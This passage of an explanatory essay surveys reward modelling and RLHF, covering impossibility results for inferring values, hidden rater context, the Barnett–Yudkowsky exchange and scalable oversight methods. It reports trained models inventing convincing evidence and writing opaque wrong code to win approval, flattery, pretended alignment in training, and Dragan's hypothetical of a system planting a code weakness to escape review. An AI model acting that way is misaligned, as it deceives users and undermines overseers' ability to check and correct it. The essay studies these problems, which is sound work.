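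They then gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer would have. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the better-informed algorithm found it in three, once by what the team considered luck. It failed the fourth because of an ambiguity like those in inverse reinforcement learning. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. If she thinks them equally likely, her choices fit a reward of 10 for each. They also fit a reward of 110 for success with errors hidden and −90 for success with errors shown, which would train a system to hide errors.

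Lang and colleagues also proved that when the rater's choices leave no such ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In practice, though, it is hard to know what thousands of raters believe.

### Higher approval without better answers

Lang's examples are tiny simulations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes real people worse at judging a language model. They used two tasks in which they could independently check whether the model was right. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

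The team fine-tuned a small model with about 7 billion parameters for each task, then trained both further with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

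They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task to judge answers from before and after the reinforcement learning. The judges had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and didn't know which version they were judging. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in every case.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
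|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort on the answers from after training as on the earlier ones. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and took 558 seconds on the later programs against 540 on the earlier ones. Yet between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the setting, did worse on the later answers. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

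Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the effect comes from an imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning alone. The experiment doesn't fully separate the possible sources of the imperfection. The programming reward came from tests, not people, although it agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). In the reading task, part of the damage may come from a reward model that generalised badly, as in Gao's experiments, and not from the raters' mistakes.

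The experiment does show that a system trained on a flawed imitation of human approval can learn to win the approval of real people who played no part in its training. Judges with more resources, or with the tools that researchers are developing to help raters, might resist it. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and the study covers only two tasks.

### Raters who want different things

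A reward model can go wrong even when its raters make no mistakes, if they differ from each other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, what instructions they were following, and the passing influences that make people inconsistent.

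Their main theorem shows that a reward model fitted to such choices with the Boltzmann formula, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is how often each answer wins on average against all the others, and a voting rule of the same name ranks election candidates in an equivalent way. Ranking answers by Borda count differs from ranking them by how much good they do on average.

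In one example, a chatbot advises American students on university applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for university. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to all the users' choices makes it mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

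The Borda count also depends on which answers are in the comparison set. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer advice about private tutors to advice about the grant, and the rest prefer the grant. With only these two answers, the reward model ranks tutors first. Now add four vague answers, which the majority rank last and the minority rank between the grant and tutors. Advice about tutors still wins 80 per cent of its comparisons. Advice about the grant wins 20 per cent against tutors and 100 per cent against each vague answer, an average of 84 per cent. The reward model now ranks the grant first, although no user's preferences have changed.

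Pooling comparisons does no harm when hidden context acts like noise that affects every answer in the same way. Outside that case, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their model also uses the same term for a rater's mistakes and a rater's unusual preferences, so a developer can't tell from the choices which of the two they are averaging over. This is the same problem as separating a planner from a reward function, but across many raters.

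They offer a partial fix, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model fitted to both sets scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get around an assistant's safeguards. A version that used the bottom of each answer's range did so on 13.4 per cent, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for the standard model. The method detects that raters disagree without any record of why, but the decision to be cautious when they do was the researchers' own.

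### Ordinary data problems, or a confirmation of the theory

Good evidence supports the view that these are ordinary engineering problems. Raters mostly prefer true answers, and the biases in their choices are small. Sharma and colleagues improved Claude 2's reward model just by placing a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation it scored. OpenAI reversed its update within days. None of this looks like the worst case in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where every reward function fits the data equally well.

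The experiments also cannot confirm the theorem, which is mathematical and predicts no particular error. Anyone who knew that people like agreement and overlook bugs could have predicted these results without it. But the experiments can show whether the theorem's conditions hold in practice, and in one important respect the conditions do hold. The improvements that dealt with raters' errors used information from outside the comparisons, such as an answer key, a request for the truth or a written standard of behaviour.

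So these are data problems, and many of them can be fixed, but not by collecting more of the same data. Some tasks have outside checks, so the pessimists' conclusion is too strong. The engineering reading is still too optimistic, because Wen's team could measure the harm only where it had correct answers to compare with.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. For example, assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, which is a mistake however good the argument is. Calling it a mistake still requires a normative assumption, in this case that the user's liking an argument is irrelevant to its quality.

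## Do language models already supply the missing assumptions?

Nearly everyone agrees that a user liking an argument doesn't make it better, and many people have written this. People have also written about tired people who order food they don't much want, and gamblers who wish they could stop. Language models learn from this text. If they have picked up the assumptions people use to understand each other, developers may already have the premise that behaviour can't supply, even though nobody has managed to write it down.

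Armstrong, who had attributed people's success at reading each other to shared mental machinery, has made this claim himself. Stuart Russell had questioned how much the impossibility result matters in practice. He said it would be ridiculous to suppose that when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong replied that he had tried to lose to his own young daughter and sometimes won anyway. The two cases differ in context, such as whether the players compete for real dollars or Monopoly money. When Armstrong described both situations to GPT-3, he got the answer that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat the computer, but that with a daughter he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

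Armstrong concluded that language models get around the problem, with two caveats. They work on descriptions, so someone has to make sure that a machine acting in the world applies words like "flourishing" as people do. And people have no definition of such words that covers every future situation.

In this debate, a model "knows" what people value if it answers most questions about their values correctly. This definition doesn't cover whether that knowledge guides what the model does.

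### What the text adds to the mathematics

Bayes' rule shows where the text comes in. For a planner p, a reward function R and an observed policy π,

P(p, R | π) ∝ P(π | p, R) × P(p, R).

For every pair that is compatible with the behaviour, the first factor on the right is 1, so observation doesn't change the relative probabilities that the prior P(p, R) gives to those pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity is a poor prior. A language model offers a different one, based on what people have written about each other rather than on the choices of the person being observed.

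Suppose Maria orders a takeaway every workday, and also buys vegetables every Sunday and throws them away on Friday. The numbers here are invented:

| Explanation | Probability before the vegetables | Chance that she would keep buying them | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers takeaways | 74% | 5% | 23% |
| She would rather cook but is too tired | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| She hates whatever she chooses | 1% | 5% | 0.3% |

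The vegetables change the conclusion only because of the first two columns, and neither comes from watching Maria. Someone who thought people buy vegetables mainly to feel virtuous would fill in the table differently. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a way to get the middle column from a language model. Sentences that infer a person's goal from their actions are rare and often wrong, but descriptions of how people behave are plentiful. Developers could therefore ask the model how someone with a given goal would behave, then work backwards from the answers to the person's goal.

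The theorem covers writing as much as any other behaviour, so a language model has not inferred anyone's values from behaviour alone. It has learned to predict how people interpret each other. The normative assumption enters when a developer decides that those interpretations are roughly true.

That is still a big gain, because stating the decision takes one sentence, far less than a full account of human error would. But the developer also accepts the faults of the interpretations, including disagreements between cultures and a tendency to go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

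### Values that nobody has shown

A capable machine will encounter many situations to which its user has never reacted. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as their health.

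On this account people value many things for what they lead to. If V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to someone, and r(o) is its value for its own sake, then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that the person expects o to make to the value they get from a further outcome xᵢ. Say Maria puts the value of having flu at −10 and of not having it at 0. She believes that her risk is 30 per cent without a vaccination and 10 per cent with one. The impact of the vaccination is then (0.1 × −10) − (0.3 × −10) = 2. If she thinks she is immune anyway, it is 0.

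An observer who knows a person's beliefs can also infer her desires from her actions. If Maria gets vaccinated, for example, the observer can conclude that she wants to avoid flu. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might show only that being vaccinated is rewarding, because a list of rewards doesn't include the reasons behind them.

De Font-Reaulx takes this to refute the common view that human values are irreducibly complex. The argument does reduce the number of values a machine has to learn separately. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's examples, because people want the variety he described for its own sake, so that value belongs in r(o), which the formula takes as given. The argument also needs a further assumption about the planner, that people reason sensibly from ends to means, and the paper reports no experiment testing how often this holds.

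De Font-Reaulx would build this reasoning into explicit models of how a person thinks. He accepts that statistical learning from large populations can predict what music someone will like, but expects it to fail for unprecedented events. Language models have made the contrast less sharp, since there is plenty of text about scorpions and a model trained on it can give the right answer about the bedroom. New kinds of catastrophe are a harder test, but he is optimistic even about those, because people can predict that others would want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has yet seen.

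The discussion so far concerns how a machine could know a person's values. The paper assumes that the machine's goal is to maximise its estimate of those values, and it leaves open what the machine should do when they rest on a mistake, such as whether it should help someone smoke if he does so only because he believes that smoking is nearly harmless.

### Barnett and Yudkowsky

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a LessWrong post by Matthew Barnett, began the best-known dispute over whether such knowledge counts as progress. Barnett claimed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does (which he called value identification) and to make an AI care about maximising that function. He argued that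 GPT-4 had made value identification look much easier than MIRI had suggested, because developers could describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome was good.

He distinguished this from merely understanding human values, since a system that understands them might lie about them or keep quiet, while GPT-4 gave its judgements openly. He also said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

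Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. But Barnett had not said he did, and the post now opens with a warning against that reading. His more relevant point was that getting human value into an AI's preferences is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model". He argued that the complexity of human values matters because nobody knows how to put anything into an AI's preferences reliably, and a complicated thing is harder to put there than a simple one. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. They might be useful if such a machine were possible, but they don't address the reason it doesn't work.

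MIRI's older writing supports both men to some extent, because it treated specifying values as a serious difficulty but also said, long before GPT-4, that a system's knowing them would not be enough. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed and that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk he called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after being told to fill a cauldron, a fairly realistic picture of AI. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read. The same passage said that even if a system were clever enough to work out the intended goals, its makers would also have to build it to pursue them.

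Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language this well so early. One reader observed in a later review of the post that people had always thought that a superintelligence could work out human values, but that by then it would be too late to use the answer.

Participants disagreed about whether it is useful to have the answer early. One summarized Barnett's case, in terms Barnett accepted, as the claim that programmers now need only a very short instruction telling the machine to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody would call it progress on alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone doesn't know the situation and thinks more slowly than the machine, while a language model can be part of the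 machine and draw on everything the machine uses to plan.

Neither side of this exchange addresses what happens when a machine searches for outcomes that the judge rates highly. Barnett's standard of judgement "about as good as humans" is a reasonable reply to MIRI's stories about wishes and brooms, but a powerful optimiser would seek out the unusual outcomes that such a judge overrates, as in the experiments by Gao's team.

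### Why caring might be harder than knowing

Another critic argued that we should expect knowledge without the matching motives. In the critic's phrase, reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because a defect in reasoning about psychology will probably also show up in economics and biochemistry, and training will correct it. A system with the wrong preferences can be just as good at all of these subjects.

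An opponent answered that developers choose which errors training penalises. If half of the training examples test whether the system does the right thing, then training penalises wrong behaviour as much as factual errors. The critic replied with the example of a system whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi instead, and believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that. It would behave perfectly in training, so training would not correct its goal.

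The impossibility result applies here too, with the AI in Maria's place. Training responds to behaviour, and the same good behaviour could come from a system that wants what its makers want or from one that is only pretending to. This is a weak reason to believe that any particular model is pretending. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, and nobody offered a test that settled the question. Developers can examine a network's internals far more easily than a brain's, but the parts of a network, like those of a brain, have no labels.

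Vojta Kovarik, another reader, raised a more practical question. He was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, and doubted only that they would still do so in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger optimisation. He would change his mind if, for example, developers could build language models that users can't talk out of their safeguards, without relying on separate input and output filters.

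A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but not his argument, which he restated in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 people expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This is the best evidence in the exchange that models' knowledge guides their actions, because a model that acts on the intended meaning of an instruction is using its knowledge of people, not just reciting it. But the evidence comes from ordinary requests, where users can see whether they got what they asked for. It is much weaker for cases like Wen's reading task, where training made the models more convincing but not more accurate.

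Yudkowsky and Barnett argued again in 2024. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI. The function has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and a clever enough system may discover that drugging the person also raises its score. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, because judging is easier than producing and people can use simpler tools to help them judge. By then the disagreement had moved far from what language models know and back to whether judging is easier than producing, one of the two assumptions on which Leike and colleagues had based reward modeling.

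### The house of cards

Dragan had worked on learning people's goals since her doctorate in robotics, and by October 2024 she had spent almost a year in AI safety at Google DeepMind. In a talk that month, she described how her worries had changed. In about 2015, she imagined telling a robot to clean up a room where somebody had built a beautiful house of cards, and she was afraid the robot would not know to leave the cards alone. Shah worked on how a robot might infer this from the fact that the cards were still standing. By 2024, Dragan could ask Gemini, Google's language model, what the person meant and get the answer that they probably cared about the house of cards.

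She no longer worried much that a system would lack such knowledge. She worried instead that developers had no way to extract it and make it the target of training. They still trained on a reward model fitted to human feedback, including all its errors.

Dragan called asking the model directly a promising direction, but gave an example of why it wasn't ready. The question was whether it would be right to make people merely think they were happy if making everyone's life really better were very hard and costly. When prompted for a yes or no and an explanation, the model answered no because the happiness would be fake, but when prompted for only a yes or no, it answered yes.

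If a developer trained a system on these answers, the wording of the question would decide whether the system learned to deceive people for their own comfort. The developer could always use the answer that comes with an explanation, but that assumes more deliberation brings a judgement closer to the truth. The example also complicates the claim that the model knows what people value. Dragan said in the discussion afterwards that she had no idea what models do and don't know about human values, though she thought the models were improving.

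Her evidence is one example from a 2024 model and a general remark that rewording causes problems in moral reasoning tasks. This shows that such reversals happen but not how often, and we can't assume it holds for 2026 models. The newer tests by Yao and colleagues don't settle this, because they measured whether models kept their answers when a user objected, not how stable a model's values are when the question is reworded.

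Dragan also explained why knowledge that doesn't guide a system could make it more dangerous. Suppose developers reward a system whenever a change it writes to a program goes into use. Some changes have subtle faults that reviewers miss, so the reward model learns to value getting changes into use, whether or not they are what people want. Later the developers let the system run its own experiments with less supervision. The system can now best achieve its learned goal by planting a weakness in the company's code that lets it make changes without review.

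A system able to think of this, she argued, would also know that nobody wants it. If it believed that people wanted endless changes to their code, it would make them openly, and someone would correct it. A system that knows better and pursues the goal anyway has a reason to hide what it is doing. The story is hypothetical. Dragan said it depends on a system pursuing a goal coherently in situations unlike its training, which she did not think models could yet do very well. She thought they might acquire the ability while learning to predict text, since being able to plan towards people's goals makes it easier to predict what they do next. Later training would only have to direct this planning towards some goal that looked good during training.

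Better feedback would not remove all of these errors, because some features of the world never come up in training, and others are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A little persuasion helps a tutor, for example, but a reward model trained only on small amounts may score a great deal of it highly. Dragan suggested keeping the system uncertain about the reward function, so that it would not treat more of something as better just because a little is good. She added that this does not help when raters are systematically wrong.

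### What a reward model takes from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, called the base model, and fitting it to people's comparisons. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Stephen McAleese argued that a reward model should therefore contain all the knowledge in its base model. If so, some of the extraction that Dragan found missing happens automatically.

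Reward models do inherit values from the language models they are built on, but those values differ from one base model to another. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. It had the reward models score every token in the vocabulary (each a word or piece of a word) as a response to a prompt, then analysed the highest and lowest scorers with tools that psychologists use to study word choice.

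The team traced the differences to the probabilities that the base models give to words before preference training. When the team converted those probabilities into reward scores, the scores showed the same biases. To rule out differences in the comparisons developers had used, the team also trained its own reward models on different base models, controlling the source and quantity of the data. The inherited differences appeared again.

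This is evidence that text supplies a prior over rewards, but that the prior differs between base models. If both base models had absorbed only the same shared human assumptions, reward models built on them in the same way should have come out alike. Where the comparisons don't determine the reward, the base model does, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. A developer who chooses a base model is therefore also making a choice about values, probably without noticing.

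The finding means that comparing reward models built on different base models can expose assumptions that no rater made. It doesn't show which base model is closer to what raters want, and a reward model's scores for single tokens are only indirect evidence of how a finished assistant behaves. Developers who have a language model give the feedback in place of raters, or apply written principles, depend even more on the assumptions it starts with.

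## What practice took from the theory, and why it did not take more

The people who built RLHF had contact with the research on impossibility results. Christiano had described the problem of inferring goals from behaviour in 2015, two years before he co-wrote the paper that RLHF grew out of. Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Owain Evans read drafts of that paper. Krakovna and Orseau co-wrote the paper on corrupted reward signals whose regret bound Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed, and Evans had helped work out how to infer rewards from people who discount hyperbolically. Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote both the corrupted-reward paper and the RLHF paper.

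The people who built reward models knew the theory or worked alongside people who did. We can see how much of it they used from what they cited, which model of human behaviour they assumed, and what they did when their raters turned out to be judging the wrong thing.

### Citations and human models

Christiano's team cited Ng and Russell for a way to extract a reward function when someone can demonstrate the task. They described their method as an instance of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. In their version, the person can only state preferences. They did not cite Christiano's 2015 essay, and Armstrong and Mindermann's paper had not yet come out.

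The 2017 team treated their model of the human as a choice. Their formula adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, and they explain in a footnote that this could mean the rater doesn't care when in the clip things happen. They add that inferring the rater's discount function would also be reasonable. When raters answered that two clips were equally good, the team recorded a tie, and when raters couldn't compare two clips, the team left the pair out of the data. Zhi-Xuan's team later argued that a reward function cannot represent incomparable options. The 2017 method avoided this problem by excluding them.

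Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Raters picked the best of four texts, because someone who has read an article can judge four summaries with little extra effort. They assumed that raters chose by the Boltzmann formula, and left out the 10 per cent allowance for random answers and the option of declining to compare. They cited neither Ng and Russell nor any of the impossibility results.

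In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to pairs, collecting almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They traced their reward model to *learning to rank*, a family of methods for ordering search results by people's ratings or clicks. Search engine designers only had to decide which page to put first, so they had little reason to ask whether a click shows what someone values.

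Ouyang and colleagues used the same formula for InstructGPT. They cited Leike's reward-modeling programme for the aim of acting on the user's intention, and that programme cites Armstrong and Mindermann. These two citations connect InstructGPT to the theorem, but only weakly.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's first large study of the method, is the most open about the missing premise. The paper says the researchers did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowd workers interpret the words as they saw fit. They collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They did not focus on honesty, because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might work better for it.

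| System | What raters did | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in games and simulated robots (2017) | Picked the better of two clips, or called them equal or impossible to compare | Boltzmann, plus 10 per cent random answers |
| GPT-2 stories and summaries (2019) | Picked the best of four texts | Boltzmann |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Picked the better of two summaries | Boltzmann |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ranked several answers | Boltzmann, applied to pairs from each ranking |
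| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Picked the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers | Boltzmann |

In this respect practice went on unchanged, except that the human model became simpler. Researchers who study RLHF know that alternatives exist. The reference list of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for example, includes work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on models of human preference for learning reward functions. Lambert, who built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release, asks in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) how developers can map the complexities of human values into systems that people use regularly. He hopes the book will be a foundation for decades of research on that question, so he does not regard it as settled. He also notes that "RLHF" now loosely covers several methods, including ones that train directly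 on comparisons without a reward model.

### Changing the raters instead of the model of the raters

Developers did change how they treated their raters, because of a failure in 2019. Ziegler's summarisers, trained on 60,000 human judgements, copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news.

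The team offered two explanations. One is that raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each source, 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 6 of the untrained model's in both cases. The other is that raters may have saved time by checking mainly whether a summary was copied. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these are two pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit the same clicks. Either the raters care about accuracy and judge it well, or they care about good summaries and judge them by a shortcut.

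Ziegler and colleagues thought a preference for accuracy could not explain why raters ranked copied text so far above human writing, and concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the team wanted. When choosing among four texts, two of the researchers agreed about 60 per cent of the time and a researcher and a rater less than half the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The team also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgements had trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they rate.

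Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the raters' judgments, where a theorist might have tried to build a better model of their shortcuts. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. They also defined the task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and used raters because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. By the end raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

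The impossibility theorem assumes that the way a person chooses is fixed, but a company that hires raters can train them until their choices come close to the formula used in reward modeling. The company then doesn't need to infer the planner, meaning how a person's values lead to choices. But the raters are applying a standard the company chose, and the company can't train people it doesn't employ, such as a customer whose preferences it wants to infer from her dinner orders.

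The raters' choices looked the same whether their preference for copied text was sound or mistaken, so the researchers had to read the summaries and judge for themselves. In 2019 raters preferred a summary that repeated the first three sentences to the human-written one in 97 per cent of cases for Reddit and 89 per cent for news. Ziegler's team took this as a sign of poor rating. In 2020 newly trained raters still preferred the opening sentences for news articles. Stiennon's team checked by hand and generally agreed with them, because the human-written news summaries weren't very good. For Reddit posts, copying now did badly. The comparison between the years is imperfect, because the 2020 team had filtered the Reddit posts, but the preference for copying seems to have been a mistake for Reddit and sound for news.

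Stiennon and colleagues made another such decision about length. Their trained models wrote longer summaries, and they acknowledged that the choice of how to trade length against coverage is arbitrary. When they controlled for length, the preference for their models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, although raters still chose the larger model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

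### Limiting how far the system moves

Both teams also restricted how far training could take a model from its starting point. They credited earlier work on training dialogue and text generators for this, not the theory of value learning. If ρ is the original model's probability of writing a text and π the trained model's, they trained on

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y)),

so that a text loses reward as the trained model becomes more likely to write it than the original was. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this keeps the model from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. That is a practical answer to the worry that a small error in values becomes ruinous under strong optimisation.

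Under the restriction, the best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β), so the restriction weakens as β gets smaller. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a flattering answer 0.5 higher than a better one. With β at 1, this policy raises the odds of the flattering answer over the better one by a factor of about 1.6. With β at 0.1, which Ziegler's team used for news summaries, the factor is about 150, and with 0.03, which they used for Reddit, it is about 17 million. In practice their training stopped short of this optimum. The restriction works well against strange text that the original model would almost never write, but it does little against flattery, which the original model already writes quite often.

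Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that the negative of a person's reward function fits their behaviour as well as the true one does. In 2019 an accident in Ziegler's project showed what a reversed reward function can do. A programming error flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the restriction that kept the text natural. The model therefore kept writing natural text while being trained towards the lowest possible score. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

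The fault was in the code, not the inference, so it is no evidence that reward models learn reversed values. It does suggest that a complete reversal would be obvious to anyone who looked, whereas a reward model that scores flattery slightly too high can go unnoticed.

### Helping people judge hard tasks

Ziegler's team gave a safety reason for working on language. They saw it as a step towards methods that help people supervise AI on tasks too hard to judge alone. One such method is *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed it in 2018, and all three also co-wrote Ziegler's paper. The paper cites early evidence that debate between systems quoting from a source text helped question-answering systems to generalise.

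Christiano explained a related method, *iterated amplification*, in the comments on Vika's 2018 announcement. In the amplification step, an agent becomes more capable, for instance by splitting a task into pieces and having copies of itself solve them. In the distillation step, developers train a faster agent to match the result, then repeat both steps. Christiano hoped that each step would preserve alignment, though he expected almost all the difficulty to be in one of them. He and Irving thought that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

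Leike used the same discussion to explain his own method, recursive reward modeling, as a game. One agent proposes a plan x, a second names the worst weakness y it can find in the plan, and a person judges whether the plan survives the criticism. If φ(x, y) stands for the judgement that it does, the first agent is looking for a plan x for which φ(x, y) holds whatever weakness the second one names. The person only has to judge one criticism at a time.

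This helps with mistakes that a rater would recognise once somebody pointed them out, such as a hidden bug or a false quotation. It could even help with flattery, if the critic mentions the compliments and the rater then discounts them. But counting the rater's second opinion as the better one is a normative assumption, and φ is still a person's judgement, with whatever biases the criticism doesn't remove. Ziegler's team and Leike justify these methods on the grounds that people can't evaluate hard tasks, and neither presents them as a reply to the impossibility results.

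Leike described the limits of recursive reward modeling in a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). If an agent designed a computer chip, one assistant would report on the chip's speed and another on its heat, and each might need assistants of its own, down to a level that people can judge directly. He thought three to five levels might be enough for many tasks, and said his team had hardly studied how errors build up. If each level is right 95 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the final verdict, that verdict is right 86 per cent of the time with three levels and 77 per cent with five.

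He also said that the method probably doesn't suit tasks that are hard to ground in evidence, such as moral philosophy. People could judge whether an agent's book on the subject was new and interesting. But to make real progress, he would have to change his own values in the right direction, and he didn't know how to evaluate that. The theorem applies most directly here, because no amount of help with judging supplies the assumption about which judgement is right.

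### Written principles, rubrics and automatic checks

In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers were letting crowd workers decide what "harmless" meant. By December, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), they had written part of the definition down as a short list of principles, which a language model used to judge answers for harmlessness. They used human comparisons only to make the assistant helpful. The aim was to make a helpful assistant harmless as well, without asking people to label harmful answers. The reasons were scale and cost, and were unrelated to what behaviour can reveal about values.

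A principle can still correct a bias that raters share, which no number of their comparisons can do. In the earlier flattery example, raters preferred an answer that was one unit worse in quality but had three more units of flattery. A judge instructed to ignore compliments would rank the two correctly even if it followed the instruction imperfectly, as long as it gave each unit of flattery less than a third of the weight of a unit of quality. Anything the principle doesn't specify comes from the judge's training text and the biases of its base model.

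Anthropic has since published a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec, both longer documents on how their models should behave. They include explicit normative assumptions, such as which kinds of approval a system should not seek, and OpenAI's testers could judge the GPT-4o update of 2025 against such a standard. The theorem still applies, because an assistant told to respect Maria's long-term interests has to work out from what she says and does whether those interests include cooking.

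There is also no clear line of influence from the theory to these documents. In 2024, two years after *Constitutional AI*, Zhi-Xuan's team argued for aligning each system with standards for its role, so in this case practice came before the philosophical argument for it. The idea that Armstrong's normative assumptions inspired the companies is conjecture.

*Rubrics*, lists of separate criteria for judging an output, have a documented precursor in Ziegler's paper. Choosing the best of four flawed summaries forces a rater to weigh accuracy against coverage and grammar, and even careful raters weigh them differently. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that averaging more labels doesn't remove all the difficulties. For quality control, they proposed asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, because two people who disagree about its worst problem may still agree that both problems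 are real.

With a rubric, the developer rather than the rater decides how much each quality counts. Suppose one summary scores 7 for accuracy and 4 for coverage, and another scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the second wins by 12 to 11. If accuracy counts double, the first wins by 18 to 17. The raters' scores are the same in both cases, so the developer's weights decide which summary the system learns to prefer. A reward model fitted to raters' overall choices also weighs accuracy against coverage, but nobody has written those weights down.

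Developers can also reward outputs that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests or an answer that matches a known solution. The theorem does not apply here, because nobody infers anything from a person's choices, but the argument about leaving things out does. When Wen's team rewarded a model for programs that passed two simple tests, people became more likely to accept its programs, although the programs were barely more often correct. Such a check is only as good as the list of things it checks, and no such list exists for whether Maria should leave her job.

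### Why the theory did not change more

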